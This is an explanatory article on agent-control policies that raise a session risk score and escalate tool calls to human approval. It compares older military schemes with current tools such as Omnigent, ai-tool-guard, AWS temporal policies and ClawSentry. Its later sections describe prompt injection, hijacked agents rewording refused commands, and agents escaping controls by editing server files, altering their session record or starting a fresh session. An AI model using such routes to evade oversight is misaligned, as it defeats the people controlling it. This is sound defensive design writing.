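# Policies that tighten an AI agent's permissions as a session's risk score rises

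## What does it mean to tighten an agent's permissions as risk builds up?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools to do things like read files, fetch web pages or run commands. Some software that controls agents records what an agent has done and becomes stricter as risky events add up. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. In the first minute, the agent edits a source file, and the software allows the edit without review. Over the next hour, the agent reads a web page from an unknown site and a file of confidential customer data. If it then proposes the same edit to the same file, the software makes it wait for the programmer's approval because of what it has read since the first edit.

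A tool call is an action that an agent proposes, with the tool's name and its arguments (here the file's path and the new text). A session is the series of messages and tool calls that the control software tracks in one record. A policy is a rule, enforced outside the model, that determines what happens to each tool call. There are three possible decisions: *allow* runs the call, *ask* holds it for a person's approval, and *deny* refuses it. A change from allow to ask, as happened with the second edit, is an escalation.

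Enforcement sits outside the model because an attacker may be able to steer the model. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and the agent that reads them may follow them as if the user had given them. The web page the agent read may have carried such instructions, and the confidential file gives a hijacked agent something to leak, for instance by copying it into source code that other people can read.

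A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same call every time, regardless of what the agent did earlier in the session. Zaharia, Nasi and colleagues describe this problem in *Contextual Policies in Omnigent* to make the case for their own product, an open-source layer that wraps existing coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Their example is an agent that pushes code to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share it. The push is generally fine if the agent has just written a feature for an engineer, but risky if it has just downloaded an untrusted page. Always allowing the push leaves the agent free to make it after downloading the page, always denying it blocks ordinary work, and always asking for approval produces so many requests that users tire of them and may approve them without much thought.

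Fixed rules also don't account for how many times an agent takes an action. One email from a sales representative's agent to a customer is normal, but thousands point to a bug or a break-in. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case, in which an injected log entry leads an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service down.

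Omnigent keeps a risk score for each session, which rises when risky events occur. A routine tool call might add a point or two, while reading a document that the user has marked as highly confidential adds far more. While the score is low, the agent works without interruption. Once it reaches a threshold, a request to send an email or share a file returns "ask" instead of "allow". In one demonstration by Zaharia and colleagues, a web search is enough to raise the score to the threshold, and the next email needs a person's approval. They report no measurements of how well this works.

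### Risk limits for human users

Security researchers worked on this idea for people with access to state secrets long before there were AI agents. In 2004 JASON, an independent panel of scientists that advises the US government, examined the military's system for classifying information and found that soldiers were going around it. For example, imagery from Predator drones in Iraq counted as unclassified, and the troops protected it with improvised procedures. According to The Washington Times (2004), the panel complained that nobody could turn a "knob" to trade security against operational needs.

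JASON's alternative was to set a limit on total risk first. In the passages quoted in Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the panel wanted the country to decide how many secret and top secret documents it could tolerate losing in a year, and what chance it would accept that a given technical capability or human source was compromised. None of these figures could be zero, since then "all operations stop, because all operations entail some nonzero risk". The panel called minimising risk "the wrong metric" and wanted sharing to increase until it reached the limit.

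Within that total, JASON wanted to judge each transaction by its own risk, whereas the existing system judged each document by its label. For example, showing a cleared person a document once on a secure screen is less risky than giving them a paper copy. According to *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007), the panel also sketched a unit of account, a token that stands for the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance see one document, on screen only, for one day. People could trade tokens for different kinds of access. Cheng and colleagues point out that JASON did not supply a mathematical model for calculating how many tokens an access should require.

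The related term "risk-adaptive access control" often comes up in this context, but it can mislead. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary has two definitions of it, and neither includes a risk total that builds up over a session. The more detailed one, in NIST's *Risk Adaptive (Adaptable) Access Control*, bases access decisions on the user's identity, the needs of the mission, and the security risk between the user and the system. That risk depends on factors such as the strength of the login method and the user's physical location. The other definition mentions only operational need, risk and heuristics.

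In the concept paper *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, software estimates the risk of each request from the people, machines and surroundings involved, and compares it with the level that the policy accepts for that piece of information. If the risk is too high, the policy may still let a pressing operational need outweigh it, and a supervisor may have to attest to that need. This step is an early counterpart of the ask decision. An object's access history also feeds the risk estimate, and the software stores every decision to make better ones later, mainly by improving the estimates. The paper does not include a running total for each person that would bring refusal closer with every document.

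### Fuzzy MLS and the middle band

Cheng and colleagues, a group from IBM and the US Department of Defense, did build a running total. They started from multi-level security (MLS), the classic military scheme in which a person may read a document only if the person's clearance is at least as high as the document's sensitivity and covers the document's subject categories. In place of that yes-or-no test they put an expected loss:

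risk = (value of the information) × (probability of unauthorised disclosure)

The probability has two parts. P1 is the chance that the reader gives in to temptation and leaks the document, and P2 is the chance that the reader accidentally reveals more than the organisation is willing to accept. The combined probability is P = P1 + P2 − P1·P2, the chance that at least one of two independent events happens.

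For P1, they first compute a "temptation index" from the document's sensitivity level *o* and the reader's clearance level *s*:

TI = a^(o − s) / (m − o)

Here *a* is a number above 1, and *m* is a number above the highest sensitivity level that a machine should decide about. The index rises steeply as the document's sensitivity exceeds the reader's clearance, and an S-shaped curve then turns it into a probability. With their sample settings (*a* = 10, *m* = 11), a document at level 5 gives P1 of about 6% for a reader cleared to level 5, about 21% for a reader cleared to level 4, and practically 100% for a reader cleared only to level 3. So the formula gives nearly the same answer as the old rule except when clearance and sensitivity are close, which is where Cheng and colleagues want to permit calculated risks. They concede that the probabilities are guesses, but argue that every access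 policy is a guess and that people can at least see and adjust the guesses in this one.

The result falls into one of several bands. The system allows access below a "soft boundary" and denies it above a "hard boundary". Between the two, it allows access *with risk mitigation*: closer auditing, running the user's program in an isolated environment, or charging the risk to the user. This middle band is not equivalent to today's ask decision. Cheng and colleagues saw time-consuming human approvals as part of the problem with the ad hoc exceptions they hoped to replace, and their appendix mentions human review only as one possible deterrent against misuse.

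Each user has a risk budget, and an access in the middle band uses up the amount by which its risk exceeds the soft boundary. If the soft boundary is at 10 units and the access carries 14, it uses up 4. This keeps the organisation's total risk below the sum of all the budgets, which provides a way to enforce JASON's overall limit. The prototype, part of an IBM data-analysis system called System S, was slightly stricter. The organisation divided its maximum risk among its employees, and the software subtracted the whole estimated risk of each query from the employee's share. As that share shrank, the employee could no longer run the riskier queries.

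To limit damage, Cheng and colleagues also suggest restricting a user's future access based on the accesses already granted. They were concerned that under MLS, a series of permitted reads can add up to a collection more sensitive than any document in it. A rule that checks each read separately can't detect this.

The Fuzzy MLS budget and an agent's risk score are both running sums, but they differ in what they add up. Each charge in Fuzzy MLS stands for damage that may follow from the access just granted. Reading a hostile web page may do no damage itself, but it adds points to an agent's score because it makes the agent's *later* calls more likely to serve an attacker. Reading a confidential file is closer to a Fuzzy MLS charge, though it also raises the stakes of later calls. A session score adds these together, usually in points that have no unit. Cheng and colleagues at least meant their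 risk to be an expected loss, whereas a score of 40 on an agent's session is neither a loss nor a probability unless someone has calibrated it as one.

### Why agents may suit the idea better

Little of this reached everyday use. Du and colleagues, who revived the approach for agents in October 2026, describe it in four steps: score the risk of each access, add up the scores over time, set a threshold for the task or the user, and decide by comparing the total with the threshold. They say it saw little adoption for people, perhaps because conventional permissions, which an owner grants or which come with a job role, already struck a reasonable balance. Those permissions are often broad enough to let an employee do serious harm. They work tolerably because most employees act in good faith, because audits and the threat of punishment deter many of the others, and because a person can only do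 so much in a day.

An agent weakens each of these supports. It acts at machine speed and in long sequences, so a month-end audit comes far too late. It may take steps that the rules permit but that a human employee would rarely take. And real-world consequences do not deter it. This last point weakens the older designs more than Du and colleagues spell out. Fuzzy MLS relied on managers to reward the users who achieved the most for the risk they took on, and on auditing to support administrative or legal action. An agent has no career to protect. The person who started it does, but does not choose the individual calls. Controls that rely on fear of consequences therefore lose most of their effect, and more depends on controls that act before a call runs.

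This argument rests on how agents differ from people, but the history of the idea is more complicated. *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* lists obstacles other than older permissions being good enough: the supporting infrastructure did not exist, meaningful risk calculations were hard to produce, and law and culture stood in the way of showing secrets to uncleared people. The first obstacle is much smaller for agents, because their calls already pass through software that can intercept and count them. The legal dispute over clearances mostly doesn't apply to them either. Risk is still hard to quantify. Du and colleagues' system, RATION, which did well in their benchmark tests, partly avoids this problem by keeping separate counts of things like tool calls and tokens (the units of text a model processes) instead of merging them into one score. When a count exceeds its limit, RATION holds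 the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. Du and colleagues mention asking the user only as an option for interactive settings.

### Call risk, session risk and trust in an identity

Much confusion about these policies comes from using "risk" to mean different things. The risk of one call is the harm it could do, given its tool and arguments. A proposed call to delete a company's production database is high-risk even if it is the first call of the session and the agent has read nothing suspicious.

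Session risk builds up from earlier events. If an agent has read a hostile web page and forty confidential files, the risk is high even if its next call only lists the files in a folder. Holding that call for approval would protect nothing, so the score normally affects decisions only about certain kinds of action, such as sending emails or writing files.

Trust in an identity is trust in the person or account the agent acts for, as measured by clearances, logins and job roles. In Fuzzy MLS, Cheng and colleagues had already separated this trust from accumulated risk, using clearance in the formula for a single access and a budget to keep the total. The separation matters more with agents. Suppose a senior engineer with a strong login and wide permissions starts a session, and an hour later the agent reads a page containing a prompt injection. The engineer is as trustworthy as before and the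 login is still genuine, but the agent still has all of the engineer's permissions and may now be following someone else's instructions. A check based on who the user is and how securely the user is connected, like the one in NIST's more detailed definition, would not detect the problem.

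## How does a policy keep a running score and act on it?

A policy with a running score is a small function. Whenever something happens in the session, the control software gives the function the saved state and the new event, and the function returns an updated state and a decision:

(new state, decision) = f(old state, event)

For a risk score, the state is one number, *s*. An event *e* adds *w(e)* points. A proposed call needs approval if its tool is on a watched list and the score has reached the threshold θ:

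new *s* = *s* + *w(e)*

decision = ask if the tool is watched and *s* ≥ θ, otherwise allow

A fixed rule is the special case in which the policy ignores its previous state. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) classifies ordinary access control this way.

A policy can keep more than a running score. *Sapien* (2026) treats a policy as a test on the whole sequence of tool calls and results. In its example, a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. The right recipient and amount appear only in the transaction history, which the agent reads after it has started, so the software records tool results and checks later calls against them. A risk score can't support this check because it doesn't record who sent the money. *ActGov* (2026) keeps more than a score but less than the full history, which it reduces to a finite set of fields, such as whether an obligation is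 still pending. A score keeps the least detail of the three, but comparing it with a threshold takes the same time however long the session has run. With history-based policies from Amazon Web Services, InfoQ (2026) reports that evaluation time can depend on the length of the event log.

### One cycle

In pseudocode, the software does this for every call:

```
on proposed_call(session, call):
    score = store.read(session)
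    if call.tool in WATCHED and score >= THRESHOLD:
        if not person_approves(call):
            return refusal to the agent
    result = run(call)
    store.add(session, points(call, result))
    return result to the agent
```

Suppose the policy for the programmer's agent in the opening example has a threshold of 50 and made-up weights. The agent has read a web page from an unknown site, and its score is 20. It proposes to read the file of customer data. The software intercepts the call and checks the score, but the tool for reading files is not on the watched list, so the call runs. The result is confidential, so the software adds 40 points and passes the text to the agent. When the agent then proposes to edit the source file, the software holds the call for the programmer because the editing tool is on the watched list and the score, now 60, is above the threshold.

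The policy updates the score after the call because the points can depend on what the call returned. *Innocent until combined*, by Sinha, Pamulapati and Khawaja, describes a related Omnigent policy in which a search for an internal document that finds nothing does not count as access to private data. A guard documented on pkg.go.dev, a reference site for Go software, uses two functions. One decides whether a call may run and waits for approval if necessary. The other updates the session's taint flag, a yes-or-no record of untrusted content, after a network call succeeds. When the guard refuses a call, it gives the model a reason so that the model can try something else.

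The order of the last two lines of pseudocode also matters. If the software gives the agent the customer data before saving the 40 points, the agent can propose its next call while the score is still 20. Saving first prevents this, and it lets the software withhold the data if the save fails.

### Where Omnigent and ai-tool-guard keep the score

Omnigent's server intercepts the tool calls of every agent that a user launches through it. The server stores the state for each policy and session, and passes that state to the policy's function at the next event, such as a tool call, a tool's result, or a model's input or output. A developer who wants a new policy writes only the function.

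It isn't entirely clear how much state the policies share. Zaharia and colleagues say that only the policy that owns a stored variable can read it, while Sinha and colleagues say that Omnigent's policies read the same session state. If the variables are private, a risk-score policy can't read a flag set by another policy and has to detect the same event itself.

Omnigent's open-source version is in alpha. Databricks, the company behind it, also runs a managed version in beta that supports only the built-in contextual policies. A team that wants to use its own scoring function therefore needs the open-source version.

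ai-tool-guard, a TypeScript library, leaves the score to the application. As ai-tool-guard's *Conversation-Aware Policies* explains, the application supplies a function that fetches the current score, and the library calls it before every evaluation and passes the result to each rule. The application decides what range the score has and how it changes. Rules can read the score, but nothing they do to their copy reaches the stored one. In the guide's example, a rule requires approval when the score is above 0.7 and the tool's risk label is medium, high or critical.

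An application can update the score with a second function, which the library calls after each decision. According to ai-tool-guard's *All Types*, this function receives the tool's name, its risk label and the decision, but not the tool's result. To add points for what a web page contained, the application has to use other code, perhaps an output filter, which runs after the tool and receives the result.

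If nobody labels a tool and the application sets no default, the library treats the tool as low-risk, so the example rule never applies to it. An unlabelled tool for writing files would stay allowed even if the session's risk score reached 1.0.

Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification from the team behind the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, also relies on the surrounding software to supply the session's data. A rule's condition compares one field in that data with a value, using operators such as "greater than" and "greater than or equal". A condition can therefore test a risk score if the application supplies one. The draft lists a call count and token usage among the session's data, but no risk score.

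Turning this into an escalation is harder. Each condition tests a single field, so one rule can't require both that the tool writes files and that the score is at least 50. A policy writer could work around this with a high-priority rule that allows harmless tools, followed by a rule that covers everything else once the score reaches 50. But a rule can only allow a call, allow it and log it, or deny it. The draft has a separate setting for human approval, but it covers all tool calls, and the default interceptor denies them when the setting is on. A developer who wants the score to trigger a request for approval has to build that outside the rules.

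### Counting the proposed call

The pseudocode compares the threshold with the *old* score, so a call's own points affect only later calls. A policy could instead add the points first and check whether *s* + *w(e)* ≥ θ. Suppose the score is 40, the threshold is 50, and the agent proposes to share a file, a watched action that adds 15 points. With the pseudocode's rule, the agent shares the file, the score rises to 55, and the next attempt to share needs approval. If the policy added the points first, the current attempt would already need approval.

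Whether a policy adds an action's points before or after the action runs hardly matters for routine edits, but it matters when one call can do all the damage. An agent with access to a command line can read a secret file and upload it in a single command. The score may be close to zero when the agent proposes that command, and points added afterwards come too late to stop it. Adding the points first helps only if the software can determine from the command's text what it will read. The policy's designers must also decide what to do with the points if the call fails or the person refuses it.

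AWS calls its history-based rules temporal policies. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that when a condition counts the same action the agent is now proposing, the count includes the current request. A rule that forbids transfers when the count is 5 or more therefore blocks the fifth transfer, although its author may have meant to permit five. Conditions about results don't include the current request, because AWS records a result only after the action has completed. A call that a policy denied is recorded as an error and never matches a condition that looks for a completed action.

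The wording of the threshold test also matters, because it determines whether a score equal to the threshold triggers the policy. ai-tool-guard's example asks for approval when the score is *more than* 0.7, but the library's prompt-injection detector flags a call when its suspicion score is *at or above* the limit. The accounts of Omnigent are inconsistent too. In *Blocking Slow-Burn Attacks*, Sinha and Zaharia write both that the decision changes when the score "reaches" 50 and that the call failed because the score had "exceeded" it. Their demonstration fits either reading, because the score jumps from 30 to 60. The web-search demonstration by Zaharia and colleagues, where the score only had to rise *to* the threshold, suggests "at least".

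When points and thresholds are round numbers, the score often lands exactly on the threshold. If each confidential document adds 25 points and the threshold is 50, an "at least" rule triggers after two documents and a "more than" rule after three. Whole-number points also avoid the rounding errors that fractions can cause. In the standard number format that most programming languages use, adding 0.1 eight times gives 0.7999999999999999, so a test for "at least 0.8" fails.

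### Calls that run at the same time

Agents often send several tool calls at once, which can cause two separate faults in a policy that works correctly when calls arrive one at a time.

Simultaneous actions can cause a lost update, in which one change to the score overwrites another. Suppose the score is 0 and the agent opens two confidential documents at the same moment, each worth 30 points, as in Sinha and Zaharia's demonstration. Both updates read 0, add 30, and save 30. The score should be 60, so it stays 30 points too low for the rest of the session. With a threshold of 50, a later email that should have needed approval is sent without it.

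The other fault is that the software may base a decision on an old score. If an agent with a score of 40 opens a confidential document and sends an email at the same time, the software may check both calls against 40. The email's text can't contain anything from the document, because the agent wrote it before receiving the document. But the email could still leak the document if it attaches the file by name, or if several agents share the session and one of them has already read it.

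An out-of-date score is dangerous when a policy limits a total. InfoQ retells an example from AWS in which a policy caps total transfers at $5,000 and three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any of them has settled. If the policy counts only completed transfers, the total is still zero and it allows all three. If it counts requests instead, it denies the third, which would bring the total to $6,000.

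If the store adds 30 to its current score instead of saving a total that the policy calculated earlier, no updates are lost, but the policy can still make decisions based on old scores. To prevent that, the software can handle events one at a time, so that the policy checks each one against the state the last one left, as Scale AI describes in its guide to such conflicts. This slows the agent down, and a call that is waiting for a person delays every call queued behind it.

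A third approach, used by a usage ledger on pkg.go.dev, is to reserve part of the limit before sending a call, so that less is immediately left for other calls. The reservation becomes permanent once the software logs the attempt to send, so a call that goes out and then fails still counts. This ledger limits the number of calls, but the same method would work for risk points when the software can estimate them in advance. When it can't, the safe course is to follow AWS's advice for its own policies and wait for the earlier action's result before starting an action whose rule depends on it.

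### When the software cannot read the score

A score can be missing because the store is down, the session is new, or a developer misspelled a field. The policy can treat the missing score as zero, treat it as above the threshold, or refuse the call.

ai-tool-guard's example takes the score to be zero if the application supplies none. This is convenient for a new session, but it also means that when the application loses a session's score, the agent regains the freedom it had at the start. The library's default makes this worse: as ai-tool-guard's *Policy Engine* warns, a call that matches no rule goes ahead.

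Under Microsoft's draft, an engine must deny a call if it hits an unexpected error while evaluating it, but a missing field only makes the condition false. A rule that denies calls at a score of 50 or more therefore doesn't apply when the score is missing, and the call gets the default, which is "allow" unless someone changes it. An author can fix this by writing a rule that allows calls when the score is below 50 and setting the default to "deny", so that a missing score leads to a denial. A score saved as text instead of a number is harder to plan for, because the draft leaves the result of that comparison to each implementation.

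AWS rejects any request without a session ID if a temporal policy applies. It also ends open sessions when an administrator adds or changes a temporal policy, since the recorded history no longer fits the rules. The agent's application then has to start a new session with an empty history. This keeps the records consistent, but if the application carries over the old conversation, any hostile web page the agent read earlier is still in its context, and the new session's history doesn't include it.

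When the risk score is unavailable, a reasonable compromise is to let unwatched calls continue and require approval for watched ones until the score is back. This slows work during an outage, but an attacker gains nothing by causing one.

### Several policies at once

A risk-score policy usually runs alongside other rules. For example, a team may also have a rule that allows all edits inside a project folder. Once the score passes the threshold, the two give conflicting results for the next edit in that folder.

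ai-tool-guard collects every rule that matches and takes the strictest decision, so deny beats ask and ask beats allow. The priority numbers that authors give to rules don't change this. It is easy to forget, and the library's own guide appears to do so. One of its examples is meant to let trusted sessions export reports without approval, through a high-priority rule that allows exports after people have approved three tools. A second rule always requires approval for the same exports. By the library's stated logic both rules match, the stricter one wins, and the trusted session still has to ask.

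Microsoft's draft offers four ways to settle a conflict between policies. By default, the rule with the highest priority wins, even if it allows a call that another rule denies. In the project-folder example, a higher-priority rule allowing edits would override the risk-score rule, however high the score. The "deny overrides" option avoids this, so a team that relies on a risk score would have good reason to choose it.

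In Omnigent, a denial from any policy overrides an "allow" from another. Sinha and Zaharia state this rule only for denials. If a policy asks for approval when the risk score rises, "ask" must also override "allow", or a more permissive policy could cancel the approval request.

### Keeping the score and the rules out of the agent's reach

To enforce a policy, every call has to pass through the policy engine whether the agent cooperates or not. If the agent has to consult the engine of its own accord, it can skip the check. The simplest way to make an agent more careful is to write the rules into its instructions and tell it to track its own risk. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* explains that this is not enforcement, because instructions make some actions less likely but don't stop the agent if it proposes one anyway.

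Instructions can also disappear during a long session, because the software has to fit a growing history into the limited text that a model can take in. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) studies how rules can go missing, weaken or become attached to the wrong thing in that process. A monitor that checks an action after the model proposes it doesn't depend on the model still having the rule.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) likewise uses ordinary code to store the state of each request, instead of relying on the model's memory of the conversation. But a second language model reads the interaction history and supplies the updates to that state, so a prompt injection that fooled that model could still corrupt the record. A fixed table of points per event doesn't have this weakness, though it can't judge what a document contains.

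Sinha and Zaharia give three reasons why an agent can't override its policies in Omnigent:

- The agent has a tool to browse policies and a tool to add one, but none to remove, edit or disable a policy. It therefore can't lower the threshold.
- A new policy takes effect only after a person approves it.
- Any denial wins, so a permissive policy that does get through can't lift an existing block.

These are the developer's own claims. Sinha and Zaharia say anyone can check them in the source code, and in their demonstration the agent failed to switch the policy off when they asked it to. That tests the obvious route, but a coding agent often has a command line as well. If the Omnigent server runs on the same machine under the same account, the agent might be able to change the server's files or stop it without using any policy tool. Microsoft's draft raises a similar concern: if an agent shares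 a process with the software that supplies the session's data, a compromised agent could alter its own record. For high-security uses, the draft recommends evaluating policies in a separate process or signing the data. The agent also should not control the labels that determine the points. Sinha and colleagues leave these to people, because an injection could otherwise cause the agent to reclassify a confidential revenue document as public.

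An agent that can't change the rules or the score may still escape both by starting a new session. In AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, the application chooses the session ID, and a new ID starts with an empty history. AWS ties each session to the caller's authenticated identity, so two callers who use the same ID get separate records. Without authentication, they share one record, and AWS calls its temporal policies advisory only in that case. When requests pass between AWS's own services, a signed token carries the ID, so the agent's code doesn't need to handle it. In other set-ups, the developer must ensure that the application picks the ID and that the agent can't change it. AWS recommends a new ID for each conversation, or one fixed ID per user for limits that should hold across conversations.

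## What should raise the score, and what should lower it?

To replace the made-up points in the earlier examples with real ones, a policy's designers need to know what each event is evidence of. Most of the events that policies count fall under one of these headings:

- *Exposure*: the agent has read untrusted or confidential content.
- *Suspicion*: a detector has flagged something, or the policy has refused a call.
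- *Activity*: the agent has made many calls, or has made them very quickly.

Exposure is not a sign of an attack, since most unknown web pages contain no injection. Software can record it without judging what a text means, using only the text's source or a label a person gave it. The score should count distinct documents rather than every read. In the slow-burn demonstration by Databricks, an agent that opens the same document twice gets 60 points, even though it learns nothing new the second time.

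Suspicion is more direct evidence of an attack, but its reliability depends on the detector. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer for agents running on the OpenClaw gateway. Its detector first undoes tricks such as invisible characters, then looks for weighted patterns, including demands to override instructions and attempts to extract passwords. A detector like this can also flag a harmless training article that quotes an attack.

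Refused calls are ambiguous too, since a hijacked agent may be probing for a way through or an honest agent may have run into an overly strict rule. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes refusals more informative by recording what the agent was trying to do and to which target. If the gateway refuses to let an agent destroy a credentials file, the agent might rewrite the command, split the job over several turns, or use another tool. A second attempt at the same result is much better evidence of hijacking than two unrelated refusals. If refusals add points and a high score causes refusals, the score can also drive itself up. A policy can prevent this by counting only the refusals that don't depend on the score.

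Activity is the weakest evidence of intent, since harmless agents are often busy. It's more useful for spotting bugs, such as an agent stuck in a loop, and for estimating how much damage the session could do.

### Combining the signals

The most common method is a weighted sum. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, use one to score single calls:

R(call) = w_t × r(tool) + w_a × r(arguments) + w_c × r(context)

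A call's score, R, is a weighted sum of its tool, argument and context risks, and the call needs approval if R is at least the threshold. Session history can affect the score because the context can include earlier calls. Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, in that order, and the threshold is 0.5. A file write with a tool risk of 0.5, an argument risk of 0.2 and a context risk of 0.1 scores 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.29, so it runs. If the agent then reads an unknown web page and the context risk rises to 0.9, the same write scores 0.53 and needs approval. The method's weakness is that low risks can offset a high one. With these weights, a call to a tool with the maximum risk of 1 scores only 0.4 if its argument and context risks are rated 0, so it runs without approval.

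Sigdel and Baral tested their rules on simulated tool calls with faults and misuse added. The strictest configuration, which included risk-based approvals, blocked 68% of the unsafe actions, compared with 60% for the next strictest. Task completion fell from 13% to 7%. The strictest configuration also removed secrets from tool outputs, so the results don't isolate the effect of the score.

Using the maximum of several risk scores keeps a high score from being hidden by lower ones. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes a system in which a language model works out which tools a new task needs. Each tool has a fixed risk score. In the paper's example, an agent responding to an intrusion wants to change a firewall rule (9.5) and restore a database from a backup (7.0). The task gets the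 higher score, 9.5, which is above the threshold of 8.0, so a security analyst has to approve the plan. The model also estimates its own uncertainty, which has a separate threshold. Exceeding either threshold is enough to involve the analyst.

If the risk score is the maximum of the individual scores, several small risks never add up to a large one. Four tools that score 2.5 each have a maximum of 2.5 but a sum of 10. Using the maximum is reasonable for judging one plan, but not for a session, because forty confidential files would score no higher than one.

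Averages also fail to rise when the same level of risk persists. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) proves that if every turn of a conversation has the same score, a weighted average of the turns equals that score however long the conversation lasts. If every turn scores 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7, the average never reaches the threshold.

A policy can also keep separate counters, as Du and colleagues' RATION does. Suppose the limits are 10 unknown web pages, 5 confidential files and 20 emails. Each number has a clear meaning, so a person asked for approval can see that the agent is about to send its twenty-first email. But a session with three pages, two files and four emails is below every limit, even though one hostile page, one file and one email are enough for a leak. A single score could catch the combination. At 5 points a page and 20 a file, this session would have 55 points before its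 first email.

If the signals are probabilities, a policy can calculate the chance that at least one of several independent events has happened:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

If an agent has read two unrelated web pages, each with a 30% chance of containing an injection, the two signals of 0.3 combine to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, the chance that at least one page contains an injection. Fuzzy MLS gives this formula for two events.

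The formula gives the wrong answer if two detectors have each given the *same* page a 30% chance of containing an injection. If both reacted to the same phrase, the second detector adds no evidence and the chance stays at 30%. Suppose instead that their errors are independent and that one page in a hundred contains an injection. The first detector raises the chance from 1% to 30%, which multiplies the odds by about 42. The second multiplies them by 42 again, which brings the chance to about 95%. The right answer could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 95%, depending on how much the detectors overlap, and a designer needs test data to measure that overlap.

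### ClawSentry's session signals

ClawSentry, a gateway that supervises coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, combines several of these methods. It rates each call on six signals: the danger of the tool (D1), the sensitivity of the target (D2), the danger of the command (D3), the session's recent risk (D4), distrust of the agent's surroundings (D5) and evidence of prompt injection (D6). In the high-security preset, the formula is:

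B = 0.40 × max(D1, D2, D3) + 0.25 × D4 + 0.15 × D5

S = B × (1 + 0.70 × D6 / 3)

Wang and colleagues take the maximum of the first three because they may describe the same danger. Deleting a credentials file, for example, is one action that involves both a dangerous command and a sensitive target. They multiply the result by the injection evidence because manipulation matters more when the call could do real harm.

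The preset's thresholds are 0.50 for medium risk, 1.20 for high and 1.80 for critical. A call whose only risk factor is a command danger of 2 scores 0.8, which is medium. If the session's recent risk is also 2, the call scores 1.3, which is high. Strong injection evidence (D6 = 3) multiplies that score by 1.7, to 2.21, which is critical.

The session signal D4 is the larger of two values. One is the number of recent high-risk events, which Wang and colleagues counted over the last 300 seconds in their benchmark tests. The other depends on the rate of calls:

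| Calls | Time window | Effect on D4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to one tool | 5 seconds | Sets it to 2 |
| 20 to one tool | 60 seconds | Raises it to at least 1 |
| 60 in total | 60 seconds | Raises it to at least 1 |

Operators can change all of these settings, and some may need to. A coding agent that opens ten source files at once would raise D4 to 2. This wouldn't affect the reads, because ClawSentry normally rates plain reads in the workspace as low-risk before it applies the formula. But an edit in the same five seconds would score 0.5 higher, enough to turn the medium-risk call in the example into a high-risk one.

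D4 measures suspicion and activity but hardly covers exposure. If an agent reads a confidential document through a call that ClawSentry doesn't rate as high-risk, D4 only counts one more call. With the benchmark setting, even a high-risk read stops counting after five minutes.

Fixed rules apply before the score, so a dangerous tool aimed at a credentials file is rated critical whatever the formula gives. For less clear-cut calls, the score helps determine which get a closer review.

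### Why long sessions look dangerous

If every call adds 1 point and the threshold is 50, a harmless session of 60 calls reaches the threshold at call 50, and any of its last ten calls that are of a watched kind need approval. The score measures only the session's length. The same problem occurs with probabilities. If the software gives every call an independent 1% chance of being part of an attack, the probability that at least one of 60 calls is part of an attack is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

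Sematext's *Risk Scores & Priorities* describes how a monitoring product called AI Agent Watch scores sessions. An event adds less to the session's score the closer the score is to 100, so many small findings rarely bring a session to the top of the scale. This slows the score's rise but doesn't lower it. An event that matches no alert rule has a risk of zero, so routine calls add nothing, which may help more. AI Agent Watch calculates the session's score only after the session has ended, which is useful for reports but too late to hold a call.

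A policy that does want to count routine calls can use decay. If the score halves every 20 calls, each new call multiplies the old score by about 0.966 before adding its own point. The score levels off when the loss on each call equals the gain:

1 / (1 − 0.966) ≈ 29

The harmless session therefore never reaches 50. With decay, the score measures the recent rate of points rather than their total. With these settings, an agent has to average about 1.7 points a call to reach the threshold. At 2 points a call, the score would pass 50 at about the 56th call and level off near 59.

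A different solution is to subtract what a normal event would score and never let the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + event's score − *k*)

Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. If *k* is 1, sixty routine calls at 1 point each leave the total at zero, while an agent averaging 3 points a call reaches 50 after 25 calls. *SafeDream* (2026) uses this method to detect attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules over several turns, and sets *k* to the average for harmless conversations, measured in log-odds.

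In *Amplify, Don't Create*, Corll (2026) instead sets *k* to the median score of harmless events. This can bring the length problem back if a few harmless events score much higher than the rest. Suppose nine calls in ten score 1 and the tenth scores 11. The median is 1, so the total rises by 10 every ten calls, and a harmless session passes 50 within 60 calls.

Corll also tested whether adding up weak signals can reveal an attack that a detector misses. Each attack spread several mild instructions over a session, such as a request to copy the code to an outside address. Each instruction scored below 0.50, the level at which the detector alone would raise an alarm. For attacks that used git, a tool programmers use to track and share code, the planted instructions raised the running sum more than harmless insertions did in 71% of pairings. For a broader set of actions, including file downloads,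 the figure was only 17%, and the instructions added nothing to the sum in any of the three attacked sessions. The detector had given almost every action there, harmless or not, a score of about 0.42, just below *k*, which was about 0.43.

The samples are tiny (the git result comes from four attacked sessions across three tasks), and Corll presents the results as a study of the mechanism, not as a working detector. But whenever a detector gives attacks and harmless actions the same scores, adding up the scores over a longer session doesn't help. Points for exposure avoid this problem because they don't depend on recognising an attack.

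### What decay forgets

Decay makes sense for activity, since a burst of calls an hour ago reveals little about what the agent is doing now. It can also make sense for suspicion, because an alarm is less worrying if a long run of ordinary work follows it. But exposure doesn't wear off, because what the agent has read usually stays in its context, the text that the model takes in each time it chooses its next step. The agent can copy a confidential figure into an email at any later point, and an injected instruction can still influence it.

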